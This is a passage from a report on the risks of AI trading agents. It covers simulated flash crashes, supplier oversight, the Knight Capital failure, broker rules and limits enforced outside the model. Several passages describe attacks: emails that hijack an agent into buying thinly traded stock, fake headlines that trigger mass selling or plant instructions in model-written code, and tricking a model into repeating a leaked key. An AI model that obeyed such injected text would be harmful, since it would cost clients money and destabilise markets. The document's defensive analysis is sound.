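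A firm needs a fallback it has tested. Suppose two model providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud host they share, they will be down together for more than four hours. Before paying for a second provider, a firm should check whether it runs on the same host as the first.

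The fallback model may also be easier to hijack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, email attacks succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.3-Codex as against Claude Opus 4.6, so a firm that switched from Claude to GPT during an outage would be more exposed. The firm might do better to let the fallback model read accounts and answer questions but not trade. For some tasks, the best fallback is for a person to take over by telephone, using a current list of open orders.

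A typical bank cannot get some assurances from suppliers at any price it would pay. A provider will not normally let customers inspect its model weights or training data, and it cannot promise that the model will resist every hidden instruction. Few suppliers could name every company in their own supply chain. Contracts usually cap compensation, often at roughly what the customer has paid in fees. For a wealth manager whose agent could lose $3 million in 15 minutes, that cap might be $50,000. JPMorgan can negotiate such terms, but a small firm mostly accepts the standard contract.

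A bank could avoid some of this by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, on its own computers. Client records would then stay inside the bank, and no supplier could switch the model off. But these models are less capable than the best commercial ones, the bank would still depend on shared packages, and it could not tell from the weights what the developer had trained into them.

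### Supervisors and the largest suppliers

A single bank has little power over a global supplier, so regulators in the EU and the UK have begun to oversee the largest suppliers directly.

Under DORA, financial firms file registers of their technology contracts, and the EU's three supervisory authorities use them to judge which suppliers are critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities weigh a supplier's importance to the whole system, the functions it supports and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. For each company, one authority leads oversight and can demand information, investigate and inspect premises. It can impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate. Its security recommendations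 are not binding, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make a bank stop using the service.

The UK Treasury designates certain suppliers as "critical third parties", which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee jointly. Unlike their EU counterparts, these regulators can write binding rules for the suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The first four, designated from July 13, 2026, were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and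 three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

Neither list includes a company whose main business is AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though that will probably change. CNA reported on December 2 that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, expects AI companies to meet the criteria in future. He said the companies were interested in joining but gave no date. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The UK process takes about six months once the Treasury takes up a recommendation, so a model provider that entered it now would be unlikely to come under oversight before mid-2027.

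Google and Microsoft are on both lists and also sell access to AI models. Those models aren't necessarily supervised, because the UK regime covers only the services that the financial system depends on. Coverage of data vendors is also uneven. Britain has designated Bloomberg, but the European Banking Authority's new guidelines on suppliers of non-technology services leave out market information services, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026).

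Both regimes single out suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system. Salesloft would be unlikely to qualify, and the lone developer behind postmark-mcp certainly would not. The bank remains responsible for suppliers this small, and it may not know that it uses them.

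## Many trading agents reacting at once

Trading agents that hold the same stock and read the same news may all sell within minutes. They can do damage together this way even when nobody has hijacked anything and no shared supplier has failed.

An attacker can profit from many agents reacting at once by publishing one false story. Suppose the attacker sells short 10,000 shares of a small company at $100 each, then publishes a false report that regulators are investigating the company's accounts. Several hundred agents read the report, and each sells all of its owner's shares in the company. The price falls to $91, and the attacker buys the shares back. The attacker makes $90,000, minus fees and any extra cost from pushing the price up while buying.

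Agents can also worsen a price drop that nobody planned. If a pension fund sells a large block of shares and the price falls, agents that sell when the price falls will push it down further. Checking the news more carefully won't prevent this, because the agents are reacting to the price.

When many agents sell the same stock, other traders may start selling too. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena point out that the agents' selling also inflates the stock's trading volume. Some institutional algorithms place larger orders when volume is high, so they may trade as if the market could absorb more than it can. That study traded one account at a time, so it could not show how many agents it takes to cause a crash. Their FARSIGHT study addressed that question with a simulated market.

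### One stock for one hour

The simulated market trades a single stock, worth $100, for one hour in one-second steps. "Value traders" know what the stock is worth. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100 and sell at the same rate for every dollar it is above. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004. This effect grows up to fivefold as the price becomes more volatile, because real markets become thinner in a panic.

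Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system, took when the researchers measured it. The agents' decisions are spread over those four minutes. They follow the probabilities that Wang and Saxena had measured for GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which usually sold everything after a fake report of an investigation. An agent that sells places a single order.

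The researchers ran each setting 50 times, with up to 800 agents. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell at least 5% below $100. Each run included one of three shocks, which began after ten minutes:

- A fake headline about an investigation reached 14 of every 15 agents on average. Without agents, the price fell by 0.1%.
- A large investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without agents, the price fell by 2.6%.
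- A larger sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes imitated the US flash crash of May 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Without agents, the price fell by 9.2% and recovered within minutes.

### The fake headline

The table shows how often the headline caused a flash crash when the agents behaved like DeepSeek. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

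| Agents | Shares they held | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |

Even 300 agents held fewer shares than the large investor, whose sale lowered the price by only 2.6%. Speed partly explains the difference. The investor sold 200 shares a second, a rate the value traders absorb once the price is about $2.50 too low (200 ÷ 80). If 200 agents spread their sales evenly over four minutes, they would sell about 233 shares a second and lower the price by about $3. But their orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares, and each block moves the price further as it becomes more volatile. Without the thinning effect, 200 agents never caused a crash. With 400 agents, perfectly even sales would still lower the price by nearly $6, and the market crashed in every run, with or without thinning.

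In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The investors did not recover their losses, because their agents had sold 63% of their shares for at least 5% less than they were worth. On average, 400 investors lost 5.2% of their combined $12 million, or about $620,000.

The old hoaxes had similar effects. After the fake Emulex press release, 200 agents using any of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs. After the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed it in every run. Luna agents had no effect because they almost always declined to trade on either story.

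Fixed probabilities could have distorted these results, so the researchers also ran a version in which Luna itself made each decision in the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with fixed probabilities.

### Crashes without an attacker

When there was no headline, the choice of model mattered much more. Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so its agents did not worsen either of the other two shocks. DeepSeek tended to sell once a position was losing money. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the 9.2% crash deepened to 17.3%, and with 800 it reached 23.7%. With 800 Gemini agents, the crash reached only 11.6%, partly because Gemini bought some of the shares that others were selling.

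DeepSeek agents also turned the large investor's sale into a flash crash, in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. Gemini agents did so in 92% of runs, but only when there were 800 of them. These rates are less certain than those for the headline result because the researchers had only nine answers from each model for each market condition. When they resampled those answers, the rate ranged from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents. The estimate for the deeper crash with 400 DeepSeek agents varied much less, from 15.8% to 18.1%.

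When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the crash deepened from 9.2% to 35.9%, because the faster agents sold again before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales.

### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls that do not depend on the model's judgment about when to stop. A fast halt froze all new agent orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. Corroboration kept an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents and the effect of the pause that US exchanges use.

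| Control | Fake headline | Large investor's sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

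The fast halt was the only control that worked on its own against all three shocks. Hard limits acted later, because they stopped an agent only after it had lost money, and 6% of the headline runs still ended in a crash. Corroboration completely stopped the headline attack but did nothing to stop agents that were selling on price. When corroboration failed for a random half of the 400 agents, for example because a second outlet had copied the story, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the fast halt and hard limits prevented all of these crashes.

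In these runs, every agent had the same controls. A firm that halts only its own agents cannot stop other firms' agents from selling, though it keeps its clients from selling at the lowest prices.

The exchange pause, called Limit Up-Limit Down, did not start in any of 300 headline runs. It prevents a large stock from trading more than 5% away from its average price over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. A gradual fall lowers the average too, and the limit with it. If a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so the price never reaches the limit. For most smaller stocks the limit is 10%, which makes a pause even less likely. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall.

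Stop-loss orders were far worse than no control. A stop-loss, which many investors use for protection, automatically sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. When each agent had a stop-loss at 3%, the first sales triggered a chain of others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The fast halt did not prevent this in the 2010-sized crash because it did not apply to stop-loss sales. Real investors buy at different prices and choose different levels, so their sales would probably be more spread out. Still, the result is a good reason for a loss limit to stop an agent from trading instead of making it sell.

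The fast halt also caused false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the hard limits, it still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

A halt could also trap investors when bad news is true, so the researchers tested what happened when the stock's real value fell by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended four to six percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. But the test used a single piece of bad news, and the value traders knew at once what the stock was worth. If a company's troubles kept getting worse, an owner whose agent had stopped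 trading could lose much more.

### Small stocks, large stocks and less uniform agents

The simulated stock is so thinly traded that selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, and the agents are unusually uniform. The researchers therefore changed one assumption at a time and ran each new version at least 30 times. The table shows how often the headline caused a flash crash in each version. All the agents used DeepSeek except in the mixed version, which used all three models.

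| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investor styles | 4% | 100% |
| Each agent decides on its own schedule, every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Most of these changes only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Separate schedules helped most, but 600 agents using them still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Giving agents different investment styles made Luna agents riskier. They had been harmless when prices fell, but some started selling when told to act as momentum traders, who buy rising stocks and sell falling ones. With 400 Luna agents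 using mixed styles, the large investor's sale caused a flash crash every time.

It takes more agents to crash a more liquid stock. When the researchers made the market two, five or ten times deeper, the number of agents needed for a near-certain crash grew in proportion. A market five times deeper took 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood, though the comparison assumes that the accounts all trade one stock on one model's decisions.

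The comparison is less alarming in dollars. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held about $1,700 in October. The 1,500 agents would hold $45 million of a single stock, equal to 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. The original 200 agents hold $6 million, as much as about 3,500 average accounts invested entirely in that stock. If the same proportions held for a stock 100 times as deep as the simulated one, agents would need to hold $900 million of it to cause a crash, more than three times the total in Robinhood's agentic accounts.

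The attack is therefore plausible today mainly for small stocks that are popular with agents. That could change quickly if agents managed large funds, since a few such agents could control as much money as thousands of retail accounts.

A large company also has more people watching it. Its press office might deny a false story within minutes, and many professional investors could buy while the price was low. The simulated value traders who play this role never run out of money or believe the headline, but real investors might. The depth of the 2010-sized crash depended heavily on these traders. With half as many of them, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 18.4% to 31.6%.

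### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An investor might hope that agents from competing AI companies would disagree enough to cancel out one another's errors. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they set aside the part of its orders that responded to the gap between a stock's price and its value, and measured how closely the remaining parts matched across models. If the average correlation between these remainders is ρ and each has a variance of σ², the variance of the average across N agents is

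(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because their independent errors cancel out, but the second term stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so adding agents would remove at most about half of the variance.

More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is thin because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models, but it is consistent with the FARSIGHT result that mixing three models barely reduced the number of crashes.

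The same study found that similar behavior can be useful. In a simulated market that showed every agent a figure for the stock's fair value, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then added eight comments per round, all claiming that the fair-value figure was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those of the random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Real news is seldom so unanimous, so this is close to a worst case.

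Shared selling rules may affect the market as a whole more than shared opinions do. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models agents that manage clients' savings across 20 large US stocks. It uses price data from 1990 to 2022 and represents the agents with equations rather than real language models. When the agents shared an opinion, they mostly moved money from one stock to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut every client's holdings at once when prices became volatile or losses grew.

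In Kohli's model, spreading clients across more AI providers had almost no effect on the worst selling. Combining varied rules between clients, trades spread over several days and a cap on the agents' share of trading reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. Agents would need to hold trillions of dollars in stocks to reach 10% of the US market, so this result is a warning about a possible future.

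Other experiments support a more optimistic view, in which agents steady prices by buying when people panic and by disagreeing with one another. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a laboratory exercise where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly traded near the asset's real value, but their final portfolios were more alike than those of human traders, which suggests that they disagreed with one another less.

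*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, provides better evidence of disagreement. It simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. Simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error all withdrew, even when economic conditions were strong. Language models never withdrew in strong conditions, but when conditions were middling, some withdrew and others did not. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* explains that each model predicted the others' behavior differently, which led to partial withdrawals that were hard to forecast.

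These results conflict less than they seem to. Language models appear to trade sensibly when their information is accurate, but an attacker's false headline gives them inaccurate information. The models in the fund experiment also had to guess what other investors would do, whereas a report of an accounting investigation gives every agent the same reason to sell.

### Official warnings in 2026

The Bank of England's position has changed considerably. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

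Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected this in a letter published in April and said the Bank was testing whether agents would herd during a selloff. The tests include Project Logos, which places AI portfolio managers in a simulated market.

Breeden went further in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), saying that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown. FARSIGHT's results suggest that such a switch would need to trigger faster than the current exchange pause.

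*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers agent use limited in the most important financial functions. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so even fewer firms may let agents trade freely. Professional traders seem to agree that the risk is not immediate. Those interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for some time because agents could go rogue and personal relationships are valuable.

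On November 16, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He added that even legitimate agents could speed up a bank run by moving customers' deposits quickly.

In Congress, questions have centered on retail brokers. On June 23, less than a month after Robinhood opened to outside agents, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Paul Atkins, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), they warned that agents trained on similar data might make correlated trades and amplify market stress.

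WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that the letter asked 13 questions, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. The lawmakers requested answers by July 31. Two weeks after that deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply.

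## Limits enforced outside the model

The fast halt and hard limits that prevented crashes in the simulated market worked independently of the model. A firm can protect its own accounts the same way. It assumes that an attacker will sometimes hijack or mislead its agent, and puts ordinary software between the agent and the market to approve or block each request. This software applies fixed rules to a few fields, such as the account, stock, quantity and price. It never processes the email or news story behind an order, so an attacker cannot use that text to get an order past the rules.

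The limits provide little protection if the agent can bypass them. An agent that holds the broker's access token can send orders straight to the broker, so the checking software should hold the token, and the agent should only be able to submit requests to that software. The agent also must not be able to edit the limits. If they are stored in a settings file it can write to, a hijacked agent can raise them.

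### The path of one order

Suppose an attacker uses an email to hijack an adviser's agent at the hypothetical wealth manager. The attacker owns shares in a small company, which trade at $5, and wants the agent to buy 30,000 of them at $8 for one of the firm's clients. The agent submits the $240,000 order.

The software first checks identity. The request carries a token that names the agent and its adviser, and the client is one of the adviser's 150, so the order passes this check. A hijacked agent still has a valid identity, so the check can only stop it from trading for other advisers' clients.

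The software then checks the stock against the firm's list of permitted investments. The stock is not among the 500 heavily traded stocks and funds on the list, so the software rejects the order. This check takes little computation and keeps an attacker from using thinly traded stocks or options, which work best for most ways of profiting from someone else's trades.

If the company had been on the list, the order would still have failed on size and price. The firm caps each order at $100,000 and rejects any order priced more than 2% away from the price on a second feed.

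An attacker who knows these limits can have the agent buy 2,000 shares at a time at $5.05. Each order is worth $10,100 and looks unremarkable, so the software also has to keep running totals. A position cap might allow no more than 5% of an account in one company. In a $500,000 account, the third order would exceed that cap of $25,000. A daily cap limits the value the agents trade across all accounts, and a loss cap stops an agent from trading once its trades have lost a set amount. The loss cap should not also make the agent sell, because automatic selling made the simulated crashes far worse.

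Running totals are easy to get wrong because they have to include orders that the market has not filled yet and stay correct when several agents trade at once. Suppose an account has $10,000 left under its cap and two copies of the agent each submit an $8,000 order at the same moment. If the software checks both orders before it records either, both pass. It should reserve the amount as soon as it accepts an order and release it if the order goes unfilled.

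An order that passes every limit but is unusual, such as the agent's first trade in an account, goes to a person for approval. The software then writes the message to the broker itself, using only the fields it has checked. If the agent had added an instruction to buy with borrowed money, that instruction would not reach the broker.

### What Knight Capital lacked

Knight Capital had several limits in August 2012, but none of them could stop the orders that cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

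Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July Knight installed new code on the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that flag arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg. The feature originally stopped sending orders when a counter showed that it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the server no longer had any signal to stop.

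The router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others.

The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so the router kept trading, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight also checked prices, but the check allowed anything within 9.5% of the market and did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Other checks examined orders before they reached the router, where the fault was, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

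The firm relied instead on people to notice problems. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Earlier that morning, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The router stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

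A hijacked agent could be harder to spot than Knight's router, because an attacker can keep each order small and plausible. A cap enforced at order entry would stop either one at the same dollar amount, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem.

### What the law requires of brokers

Knight had broken the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others access to one. *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is unreasonable, either individually or over a short period. Other controls must block orders for investments that a customer may not trade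 and keep unapproved people and accounts out of the trading system.

The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had instead signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, wording the SEC attributed to a drafting error. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

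The rule makes no exception for orders from an AI agent. A broker must keep its financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot leave them to the customer or to the company that supplies the agent.

However, the rule's financial limits are meant to contain the broker's exposure, and they protect the customer much less. If a customer has $2,000 in cash and a hijacked agent spends it all on worthless shares at the market price, the agent hasn't exceeded any credit limit. The hypothetical wealth manager has a similar problem. If it isn't a broker, the rule applies to the broker that executes its orders, which might reasonably let a firm of that size trade far more in a day than its agents should. Customers and advisory firms therefore need tighter limits of their own.

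In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes how such limits fail in practice. Some firms set limits too high for their business, exempted certain types of order from price checks, or relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them. Some raised a limit during the day without approval, or had no way to make sure that a temporary increase ended. Any of these gaps would help someone who had hijacked an agent. For example, an attacker might only have to wait until a limit was raised.

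FINRA considers several practices effective, including "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee releases it. It also recommends limits that take account of a stock's average daily trading volume. These limits suit agents well because a $100,000 order is trivial for Microsoft stock but could equal a whole day's trading in a small company's. When a firm splits a large order into small ones, FINRA suggests tracking their combined effect on the price.

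The report's advice on agents themselves is much more general. FINRA's *GenAI*, the part of the report that covers AI, explains that existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply to the technology. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It says firms may want to consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions, but none of this is a new requirement. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists trade-execution agents among the types that brokers are beginning to explore, but states that the post does not change the rules. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, has also said that AI does not change firms' supervisory obligations, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

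National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that SEC examiners plan to assess in the coming year whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties and whether the firms' controls match what they have told investors. A broker that advertises a cap on agents' trades should expect to show examiners that the cap works.

It is less clear what a broker owes a customer who uses an outside agent that the broker says it does not supervise. House Democrats raised this question in their June letter to the SEC, which, according to WSB-TV, also urged the agency to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* found that the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. The insurance on US brokerage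 accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not losses from an agent's bad trades.

The same comparison shows how much the available limits differ. Coinbase gives the agent an isolated account and lets the customer limit its capital, trade size and choice of assets. Webull connects the agent directly to the customer's main account, and its disclosures describe no separate account.

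### The wealth manager with limits

Without a cap, the wealth manager's agent could trade $300 million before anyone stopped it, and lose $3 million if it lost 1% of what it traded. With a cap of $5 million a day on the value traded, the same formula gives

L = min($5 million, $300 million) × 1% = $50,000

The table shows this limit alongside rules for payments and client records. The middle columns list the most an attacker could get through one hijacked agent.

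| Rule | Without the rule | With the rule | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may trade no more than $5 million a day in total | $3 million | $50,000 | Adjusting every client's portfolio at once |
| A person must call the client before any payment to a new or changed payee | $500,000 | Nothing, unless the caller is deceived | A house deposit due within the hour |
| Each agent may read 50 client files a day | All 4,000 files | 50 files | Finding every client who owns a certain stock |

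The cap on trading also makes the firm less dependent on a quick response. An agent placing ten $2 million orders a minute would reach a $5 million cap in about 15 seconds, and after that it wouldn't matter whether staff took 15 minutes or an hour to notice. If the firm also limits each order to $100,000, the agent needs five minutes to reach the cap, which gives staff some chance to step in before then.

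The $50,000 figure is still based on a loss of 1%. An agent that paid $2 for options worth 10 cents would lose 95% of what it spent, or up to $4.75 million under the same cap. The list of permitted investments and the price check are meant to prevent this. If the agent can trade only large stocks, at prices within 2% of the market price, the most it can overpay on $5 million is $100,000, although the stocks might lose more value before the firm sells them.

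The cap would also delay ordinary trading. If the firm manages $2 billion for 4,000 clients, moving 1% of every portfolio from one fund to another means selling $20 million and buying $20 million, which would take eight days under the cap. A manager could approve a temporary increase for those two funds only, with software restoring the old limit the same evening.

If agents share a cap, a hijacked agent could also use up the full $5 million in the first minutes of the day and stop every other agent from trading until the next morning. Giving each of 12 agents its own cap of $400,000 would confine the problem to one adviser. Clients should still be able to sell by telephone.

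The rule on new payees follows FINRA's advice on account takeovers. According to Mayer Brown (2025), FINRA advises firms to review wire requests to new or previously unused third parties and decide whether to restrict the account. The wealth manager's staff should call the client on the number already in its files, because an attacker who emails false payment details can easily include a false telephone number. Someone has to be available to make the call quickly, since a client could lose a house if a deposit arrives late.

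The limit on client files should count records returned, not searches, because a single search could return all 4,000. It also needs to apply across the whole firm. If each agent had its own limit, an email that hijacked all 12 would get the attacker 600 files. An adviser may legitimately need to search every account to find out which clients own a troubled stock, but the answer requires only names and share counts. Ordinary software could produce that list as a fixed report without giving the agent anyone's tax number.

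### A tip that emptied a wallet

Caps also limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes. On February 22, 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger who had asked for cryptocurrency, but transferred everything it held. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built the agent days earlier with $50,000 and had told it to "make no mistakes". The agent valued the loss at about $250,000, while other reports put it at $450,000, possibly because they used different token prices.

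The instruction to make no mistakes did not reduce the agent's authority. A $500 cap on each transfer would have limited the loss from the same error to $500. Finder does not say whether the wallet had a cap, but its whole balance left at once, so it is unlikely to have had a useful one.

Finder argues that the safeguards it recommends to investors would not have stopped this transfer, partly because it took only seconds. That speed is a good reason not to rely on a person watching an activity feed, but it doesn't weaken the case for a cap, which applies before the money leaves. The owner would also need a daily limit, because an agent could empty a $250,000 wallet by repeating a $500 transfer 500 times.

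### What published trading agents leave out

Developers can build a trading agent from a published design, but few of these designs include hard limits. As part of FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading systems on nine points, four about market shocks and five about security. The systems received no credit on 39 of the 60 market-shock ratings and full credit on none. They received full credit on 9 of the 75 security ratings, each time because the design left out the vulnerable feature, such as the ability to trade, which an attacker could use to place orders.

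None of the 15 papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, has a risk team that can override a trade, but its members are also model-driven agents, which debate before they decide. QuantAgent's paper describes alerts for abnormal volatility, which also have to wait for several models to respond.

The ratings are rough, since a language model that assessed the same papers disagreed with the human reviewers on 53% of the judgments. A paper may also omit a control that the working system has, so the researchers examined the code of the seven systems that had released it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each release three times, and a separate program searched for the lines that send orders or enforce limits. The three reviews agreed on 56 of 63 ratings.

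None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss is a number the model writes in its report. FinAgent includes a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never uses it. QuantAgent's code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

The audit also found ways to bypass any limit on orders. ContestTrade and FinRobot run Python code written by the model directly on the operator's computer. The model reads news while it writes that code, so instructions hidden in a headline could determine what the code does. If the broker's access token were stored on the same computer, the code could use it to place orders without going through the order checks. A firm that needs model-written code should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds no keys and cannot reach the network.

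Other releases handle keys and saved files insecurely. When FinRobot fails to download a company filing, it passes the model an error message that contains the access key for the data service. An attacker could then trick the model into repeating the key. FinAgent prints its market-data key to the screen, and the key may end up in a log. FinAgent and FinMem also save their memory in a file format that can carry executable code, so anyone who can alter the file can run a program the next time the agent starts.

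These are research prototypes, and none of the seven can send an order to a broker. Whoever connects the code to a funded account has to add the missing limits, but their absence does no harm until then. Working institutions may have gaps too. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

### What a human approver can catch

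Fixed rules cannot determine whether a client really wants to sell everything, so some orders need a person's judgment. The approver can judge only what is on the screen, and a summary such as "rebalance the account as discussed" provides almost no information. A useful request shows the account, the stock, the quantity, the price, and how far that price is from the market price. It also shows how the order would change the account, for example by selling 80% of a holding. For a payment, it shows the account number and whether the firm has ever paid that account before. It should also show any limit the order comes close to, so that approvers don't have to memorize the limits as the staff watching Knight's screen did.

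The approver should also see the message or article that prompted the order, clearly marked as outside text. An adviser who sees that a sale began with an email from an unfamiliar address can call the client.

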